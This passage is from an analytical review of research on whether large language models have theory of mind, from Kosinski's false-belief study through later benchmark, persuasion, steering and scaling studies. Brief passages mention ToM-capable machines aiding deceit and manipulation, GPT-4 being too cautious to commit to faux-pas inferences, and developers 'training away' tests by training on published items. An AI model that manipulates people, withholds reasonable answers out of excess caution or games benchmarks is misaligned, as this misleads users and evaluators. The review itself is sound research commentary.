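A correlation this high was almost guaranteed, because eight of the models scored at or near zero on everything, two solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4 was far ahead of the rest. If the other ten had all scored exactly zero, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, whatever scores above zero GPT-4 had achieved on the two types. Any two skills that improve from older models to newer ones will correlate across those models. Arithmetic and rhyming scores probably would too, but that wouldn't show that they are one ability. GPT-4's results of 90 and 60 per cent are, if anything, mild evidence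 that the two types of task differ for a language model.

The comparison with children has not improved either. Kosinski matched GPT-4's 75 per cent with six-year-olds, still an older age than his source, the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, suggests. The researchers in those studies also scored children far less strictly. A typical child answered a question about a false belief and had roughly an even chance of guessing correctly, while GPT-4 got no credit for a task unless all 16 of its answers were right. This makes GPT-4 look worse next to children than it should. Children might also do badly on the controls, since one of the studies Kosinski cites is about a "true belief" error in four- to six-year-olds.

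Kosinski's chart puts davinci-003 level with three-year-olds because it solved 20 per cent of the tasks, a comparison that makes no sense. Three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they answer with the real location, which is the correct answer in every control. Davinci-003 did nearly the reverse. It solved 60 per cent of the tasks when they contained only false-belief stories, but failed most of those when it also had to recognise that a character was right.

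### The Chinese Room and the replaced brain

The revised paper also has a long philosophical argument, absent from the first preprint, about what would follow if a model did solve the tasks by tracking what the characters believe. Psychologists count that as ToM in people, and Kosinski asks whether they should do the same for a machine.

Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett held that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has that other people, animals or computers think. John Searle objected in 1980 with his Chinese Room thought experiment. An English speaker who understands no Chinese sits in a room and follows instructions for answering messages in Chinese. The answers are so good that people outside believe they are dealing with someone who understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows instructions, cannot understand language.

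Some critics reply that the person and the instructions together might understand Chinese, even though the person alone doesn't. Kosinski instead agrees that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but he thinks the room resembles a single neuron rather than a whole neural network. A neuron takes in signals, follows a rule and passes on the result. Nobody thinks one neuron understands Chinese, but a brain made of neurons can.

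Kosinski then imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny Chinese Room, whose operator follows instructions that reproduce exactly what the neuron did. He sides with Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who hold that such a replica would have everything the original had, including understanding and ToM, even though none of the operators knows any Chinese.

In the last step, Kosinski builds the replica up from nothing. He imagines starting with one room and adding others until there are a few million, arranged in layers like a modern language model. The rooms learn to predict the next word in Chinese texts, with each operator adjusting the instructions in response to feedback. In time the network writes like a person and solves false-belief tasks. As he adds and rearranges more rooms and gives them the machinery for neurotransmitters, the network eventually becomes the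 complete brain. A single room has no ToM and the complete brain does, so ToM must appear somewhere in between. In the other direction, it seems unreasonable that the brain should lose its abilities as soon as someone removes a few neurons, since ageing people lose many and still understand others. Kosinski leaves readers to decide whether ToM appears before, alongside or after the ability to solve false-belief tasks, and whether current models have reached that point.

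Searle would have objected to the replica, since he had considered a machine that copies a Chinese speaker's neurons with water pipes and valves and denied that it would understand anything. Even if Kosinski is right about the replica, it follows only that a machine made of simple parts could have ToM, which Ullman had already accepted. It does not follow that a language model has ToM, because turning one into the replica involves "reconfiguring" the network, and ToM might depend on that reconfiguring rather than on anything the network had when it could only predict words. Where a given model falls on that path is an empirical question, and the thought experiment has no bearing on whether GPT-4 would answer correctly when a box is transparent.

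### Does the difference matter?

Kosinski thinks that in practice it matters little whether a machine has ToM or only behaves as if it did. He quotes Turing's remark that people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing over whether others think. A machine that can keep track of what people know and expect will be better at giving advice and calming conflicts, but also at deceit, manipulation and psychological abuse. People may come to see such machines as more human, which could affect the machines' place in society and their legal status. He expects future models to infer mental states better than people do, and not only in false-belief tasks.

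Kosinski is right that a person deceived by a chatbot gains nothing from learning that it had no real grasp of other minds. But his argument depends on a machine that behaves as if it had theory of mind in general, and 40 short stories of two types cannot establish that. Davinci-003 behaved that way in 36 of the first 40 tasks. Yet if someone had told a fraudster's victim the truth, the model might well have misled the fraudster by predicting that the victim was still fooled. Whether a model tracks beliefs or uses a shortcut matters in practice whenever the situation changes in a way the shortcut does not cover.

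### How the published study was received

Much of the coverage repeated the comparison with six-year-olds, including *Can AI Understand Our Minds?* (Haas, 2024), a Towards AI blog post that began by suggesting that models may be "more socially perceptive than we imagined". Dolan's article is more careful than its headline. It gives separate scores for the two types of task and explains that some answers might come from patterns in the training data. But it quotes no outside expert and mentions neither davinci-003's earlier 90 per cent nor Ullman, so its readers could not tell that the study had been disputed.

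Kosinski went further in that article than in the journal. He told Dolan that to predict the words people write, a model has to model the psychological processes that produced them, and that language models are therefore "in essence, models of the human mind". Davinci-003 is a good counterexample. It predicted the right words in nearly all of his original stories, but his own controls showed that little of this success remained when the character was not mistaken. He had a better reply to sceptics who dismiss the models as "mere" pattern recognition, saying that human intelligence may be pattern recognition too. That is a fair point against the word "mere", but it leaves open which patterns a model has picked up.

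The most enthusiastic reader may have been Ralph Losey, a lawyer who wrote about the study for the legal-technology group EDRM in late 2024. He took it as "strong evidence" that AI has theory of mind and suggested that GPT-4's mistakes were often not mistakes. Kosinski had written only that "in some instances" a model added context that made a seemingly wrong answer correct, for example by explaining that Sam had lied to her friend. Losey also asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini for a plan to reconcile Republicans and Democrats. The plan had 11 steps and 32 action items, and he judged it beyond his understanding but "right to me on a deep human intuition level".

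The early claims also continued to appear after the revisions. An excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes Kosinski's paper as "documenting" that GPT-4 possessed theory of mind, although even in March 2023 Kosinski had called this one potential explanation. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports a score of 93 per cent for davinci-003, equivalent to the level of a nine-year-old, and then places GPT-4, under stricter conditions, at the level of a child of six or seven. This makes the newer model look weaker, but the davinci-003 score comes from the February 2023 preprint. In the published study, davinci-003 solved 20 per cent of the tasks.

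## Later evidence on the ability and its emergence, 2024 to 2026

Kosinski tested only two kinds of story. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), five months before his paper appeared in PNAS. They gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B and human participants (1,907 across the whole study). They also wrote new items for every test that was already public.

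The human participants and all three models were close to perfect on false beliefs, so the standard false-belief story no longer distinguished GPT-4 from weaker models. GPT-4 outscored the human participants at understanding hints, recognising irony and explaining why characters lie or bluff.

GPT-4's weakness was faux pas, as Shapira and colleagues had found. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story did not say, which is strictly true. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, possibly because of developers' restraints on its output. LLaMA2-70B had outperformed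 people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was simply inclined to answer that the speaker didn't know.

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning about nested mental states, such as what one character thinks another wants a third to know. They wrote seven stories with true-or-false statements involving two to six levels of nesting, and collected 29,259 answers from British adults. GPT-4 did about as well as the adults overall and better at six levels. The human benchmark was demanding because it used the majority answer to each statement, which cancels out individual mistakes.

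### Why the altered stories are hard

Strachan and colleagues tested Ullman's assumption that people would find his altered stories trivial. The GPT models did badly on the stories, as before, but the 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations. A model's failure on one of those alterations is therefore poor evidence that it lacks something people have.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the exact step where models go wrong. They took 14 stories about a transparent container with a false label, changed a few words at a time, and ran each version 20 times on the June 2023 release of GPT-4, which had solved 90 per cent of Kosinski's contents tasks.

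| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks, and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks, and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks, and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means did not help at all, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models fail these stories because they don't understand transparency. GPT-4 improved when told that the woman looked at the container, but did well only when told that she recognised the contents.

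Pi and colleagues describe the missing step as a common-sense inference. In their review *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) go further and attribute many of the errors to a limited model of the world, not to a failure to represent beliefs. That seems too generous, because inferring that someone knows what a thing is from the fact that she is looking at it means inferring a mental state, which is a large part of what the test is meant to measure. Adding to the story that she recognises the ice cream also nearly supplies the answer. The result does show that GPT-4 was not blindly repeating the label, because it used the added information.

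### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning" models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four of them (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini) on new stories built on seven of Ullman's alterations.

On five of the alterations, 34 of the 40 answers earned full marks. One of the five was the transparent container with a false label, so the problem that Pi and colleagues analyzed had largely disappeared. Across the five alterations, Claude earned full marks on all ten questions with reasoning switched on, and on four of the ten with it switched off.

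All four models failed the other two alterations. In the first, an object moves between transparent containers while its owner is away. In the second, the object sits on the containers instead of in them. GPT-5 scored half marks on the first and zero on the second, and the other three models scored zero on both. In one task, someone had moved a flower from the top of a chest. Claude wrote in its reasoning summary, "This is a classic false belief task", and predicted that the owner would look on the chest.

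De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. But the same models handled a labelled transparent container, which also requires the reader to work out what someone can see. Claude's comment suggests a simpler explanation: the model recognised the familiar plot and stopped checking the details. The results are limited evidence against the models, because there was only one story per alteration and no human comparison. An owner who has just walked in would also arguably head for the old place before noticing the flower. Stronger models have come out since.

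A larger set of results suggests the same habit. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on a reworded version of ToMi, the computer-generated stories that Sap and colleagues used. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, answered 100 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 38.5 per cent on the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent on the true-belief ones. Testing only false beliefs would therefore make it seem that reasoning had solved the problem.

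GPT-5 did better on a further variant, in which the object is moved and the containers also swap places. According to a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it assigned about 100 per cent probability to the container where the character had left the object, wherever that container now stood. GPT-4o sometimes chose the container that had taken its place.

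### Using beliefs as well as predicting them

In all these tests, the model observes a situation without taking part in it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which the model has to persuade another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. The other player is a simple program that lacks four facts about the proposals. The model has to reveal the facts that will persuade it and withhold the rest. If asked, the program answers honestly about its knowledge and preferences.

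When the persuader could see what the other player knew and wanted, o1-preview succeeded in 78 per cent of games and people succeeded in 22 per cent. When the persuader had to find this out, people succeeded in 29 per cent of games. O1-preview's success rate was 11 percentage points lower, which was not significantly better than chance. It failed mostly because it didn't ask questions and tended to start disclosing facts at once. People asked about everything the other player knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23 per cent.

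The results only partly support Moore and colleagues' conclusion that people have a causal understanding of other minds that the models lack. People did no better when they were told the other player's beliefs and desires, which is odd if they understood how to use them, and the researchers suspect that many participants struggled with the instructions. O1-preview's success rate rose to 60 per cent after it had seen one well-played game, and to 80 per cent when each turn offered an explicit choice between asking and disclosing. It seems to have been able to use the other player's beliefs and desires once it had that information, but it rarely asked for it unprompted.

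A year later, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally–Anne test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave models a list of beliefs to produce in the characters by moving people and objects between rooms. To give Sally a false belief about her marble, for example, a model has to send her out before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more than theirs across settings.

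Slater and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at producing a false belief than at answering questions about one, but they found no significant difference for GPT-5. This is good evidence that the newest of these models could do more than recognise a familiar question. But it doesn't resolve the weakness that MindGames found, because the model controls everything the characters see and never has to find out what anyone already believes.

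### What does a pass show?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what it means to "have" ToM. If a person sees an action and infers a mental state from it, one can ask whether a model given the same action reaches the same answer, or whether it uses the same procedure to get there. Most of the favourable studies address the first question and most of the critical ones address the second, so both groups can be right.

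They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by seeing its reflection and reaching for its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children. This is a clearer answer to Kosinski's dilemma than Ullman's earlier one, because everyone can see what the robot is doing.

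Nobody can see that in a language model, and psychologists haven't settled what f is for people either. Hu and colleagues list several rival accounts, in which people may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a conclusion. Until psychologists know which is right, nobody can show whether a model's procedure matches the human one. Altered stories don't fully solve this problem. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, accept that such stories can end up testing general reasoning instead of ToM. They also warn of "training away", in which a company adds published test items to its training data and the next model passes without working any differently.

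In a letter to PNAS, Pang and colleagues proposed two explanations other than ToM for the models' scores. The first is associative learning, in which a model links certain patterns of words to certain answers. The second is explicit training on ToM tasks, which they thought likely because scores had jumped so suddenly. They argued that an explicitly trained model would attribute false beliefs even to characters who had none, so it should wrongly expect a character to be misled about the contents of a transparent container.

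Shapira et al. and Pi et al. had already run this test on GPT-4, which failed it. Pi et al. traced the failure to a missing inference about what the character recognises. A model could lack that inference however it was trained, so the failure is not specific evidence of explicit training. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply to the letter.

### Looking inside the models

The model's internal workings might settle the matter if behaviour can't. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found that models' internal representations carried information about true and false beliefs. This finding doesn't establish whether the models use that information to answer. Researchers can test that by changing a representation and seeing whether the answer changes.

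Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They used Trott and colleagues' transfer stories, which end either with what a character "thinks" or with where the character "goes to get" the object. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers computed the average difference between the numbers for the two endings, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's numbers as the model processed other stories.

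Adding the "thinks" difference to "goes to get" stories made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. This internal difference therefore influences the model's answers, but it represents a feature of the wording, not what a particular character believes. The researchers suggest, much as Shapira and colleagues had, that the model has learned from ordinary usage to treat "thinks" as a sign of error.

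Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered the models' parameters instead. They used stories modelled on Kosinski's to find the parameters that most affected small open models' ToM answers. They overwrote those parameters and tested the models on Kosinski's own stories. Changing about one parameter in 100,000 cut the average score of one version of Llama 3.1 from 65 per cent to 48, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. But the altered models also got worse at copying text and at a general knowledge test. The parameters appear to help a model keep track of where words are in a passage, which any story question requires. The drop is also probably exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues reported whichever setting did the most harm.

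### Three meanings of "emerged"

Kosinski's claim that theory of mind emerged spontaneously can mean that nobody deliberately built it in, that it appeared abruptly as models grew, or that it came only from learning to predict text. These claims are independent, and the evidence for them differs.

Outsiders still cannot check whether anyone deliberately built theory of mind into OpenAI's models. Pang and colleagues inferred explicit training from the sudden jump in scores, but a jump can have other causes. The claim that nobody built it in is most plausible for the models Kosinski tested first, before his paper made these tasks famous. It becomes steadily less plausible for later models, because the test stories, the altered versions and the criticisms are all public and any developer can train on them.

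### How abrupt was it?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. If a test gives credit only when a long answer is entirely correct, models can improve steadily for years while still scoring near zero, then seem to acquire the ability all at once.

Kosinski used a scoring method of this kind, in which a model must complete 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. If a model's errors are independent and it completes each prompt correctly with probability p, it solves a task with probability p¹⁶. Under this assumption, a model that gets 75 per cent of prompts right solves 1 per cent of tasks, and one that gets 85 per cent right solves 7 per cent. To solve 20 per cent of tasks, as davinci-003 did, a model needs 90.4 per cent accuracy per prompt. To solve 75 per cent, as GPT-4 did, it needs 98.2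 per cent. The rise from 20 to 75 per cent of tasks solved could therefore reflect a rise of less than eight percentage points in accuracy per prompt.

Real errors are not independent, because a model with a fixed habit repeats the same mistakes on every task. Cutting errors from 9.6 to 1.8 per cent is still a large improvement. But the calculation shows that the shape of Kosinski's curve is not evidence of a sudden change inside the models.

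OLMo 2 allows a better test because its four sizes come from one family and Kouwenhoven and colleagues could test them before any instruction tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of that first stage of training. Guessing would score 50%.

| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
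| 1 billion | 29 | 25 | 75 | 77 |
| 7 billion | 56 | 4 | 69 | 100 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 54 | 19 | 90 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 83 | 35 | 75 |

The trend across these four models depends on the type of belief tested and the wording. Performance rose steadily on false beliefs with "thinks", rose sharply on false beliefs with "goes to get", and fell sharply on true beliefs with "thinks". Across all 17 open models in the study, larger models also did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

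### Is predicting text enough?

Comparing GPT versions can't settle this question, because OpenAI added instruction tuning and then human feedback to later ones. Tuning can also hide an ability, and GPT-4's excessive caution about faux pas may be an example.

Comparing models with and without tuning gives mixed results. Street and colleagues tested Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, which both have 540 billion parameters, and the tuned version did significantly better. Wu and colleagues ran Kosinski's stories on six small Llama and Qwen models, with and without tuning. Tuning raised the average score of three models and lowered that of the other three. Without tuning, the six models' average scores ranged from 51 to 67 per cent. A model that ignored beliefs and always reported where things are would have scored higher, at 75 per cent, because three-quarters of the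 stories are true-belief controls.

The best evidence for Kosinski's claim is in the bottom row of the OLMo table. The largest model, trained only to predict text and without human feedback, correctly answered 83 per cent of false-belief questions and 75 per cent of true-belief questions with the neutral "goes to get" wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data and confirmed that it did not contain the test stories. Text prediction can evidently produce some ability to tell informed characters from mistaken ones.

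But it was not reliable, because changing the ending to "thinks" cut the true-belief score to 35 per cent. This also undermines the test Pang and colleagues proposed. Before anyone had tuned it, OLMo 2 already attributed false beliefs where there were none, so a model can make this mistake without explicit training on ToM tasks.

The ability also does not simply come with fluent language. OLMo 2 passed a standard grammar test after training on 0.05 per cent of its training text, but did not beat chance on false-belief tests until it had trained on 12.5 per cent. Later tuning improved the smaller models' scores on false-belief tests and lowered the largest model's scores on true-belief tests. In the wider set of models, training for reasoning increased the effect of the wording.

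Trott and colleagues use language models to study human ToM. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if the probabilities a language model gives to words fully explained how people answer false-belief questions, then people too could in principle acquire ToM from language alone. So far, these probabilities don't fully explain people's answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that in the Trott group's latest study, larger models predicted human answers better, but still not completely.

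OLMo 2's training data did not include the test stories, but the tests closely follow the Sally–Anne plot, which the largest model may have learned from other examples. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose training models on text that contains no stories of this type. If such a model still distinguished mistaken characters from informed ones, it would have learned to do so from ordinary writing about people, as Kosinski supposed.
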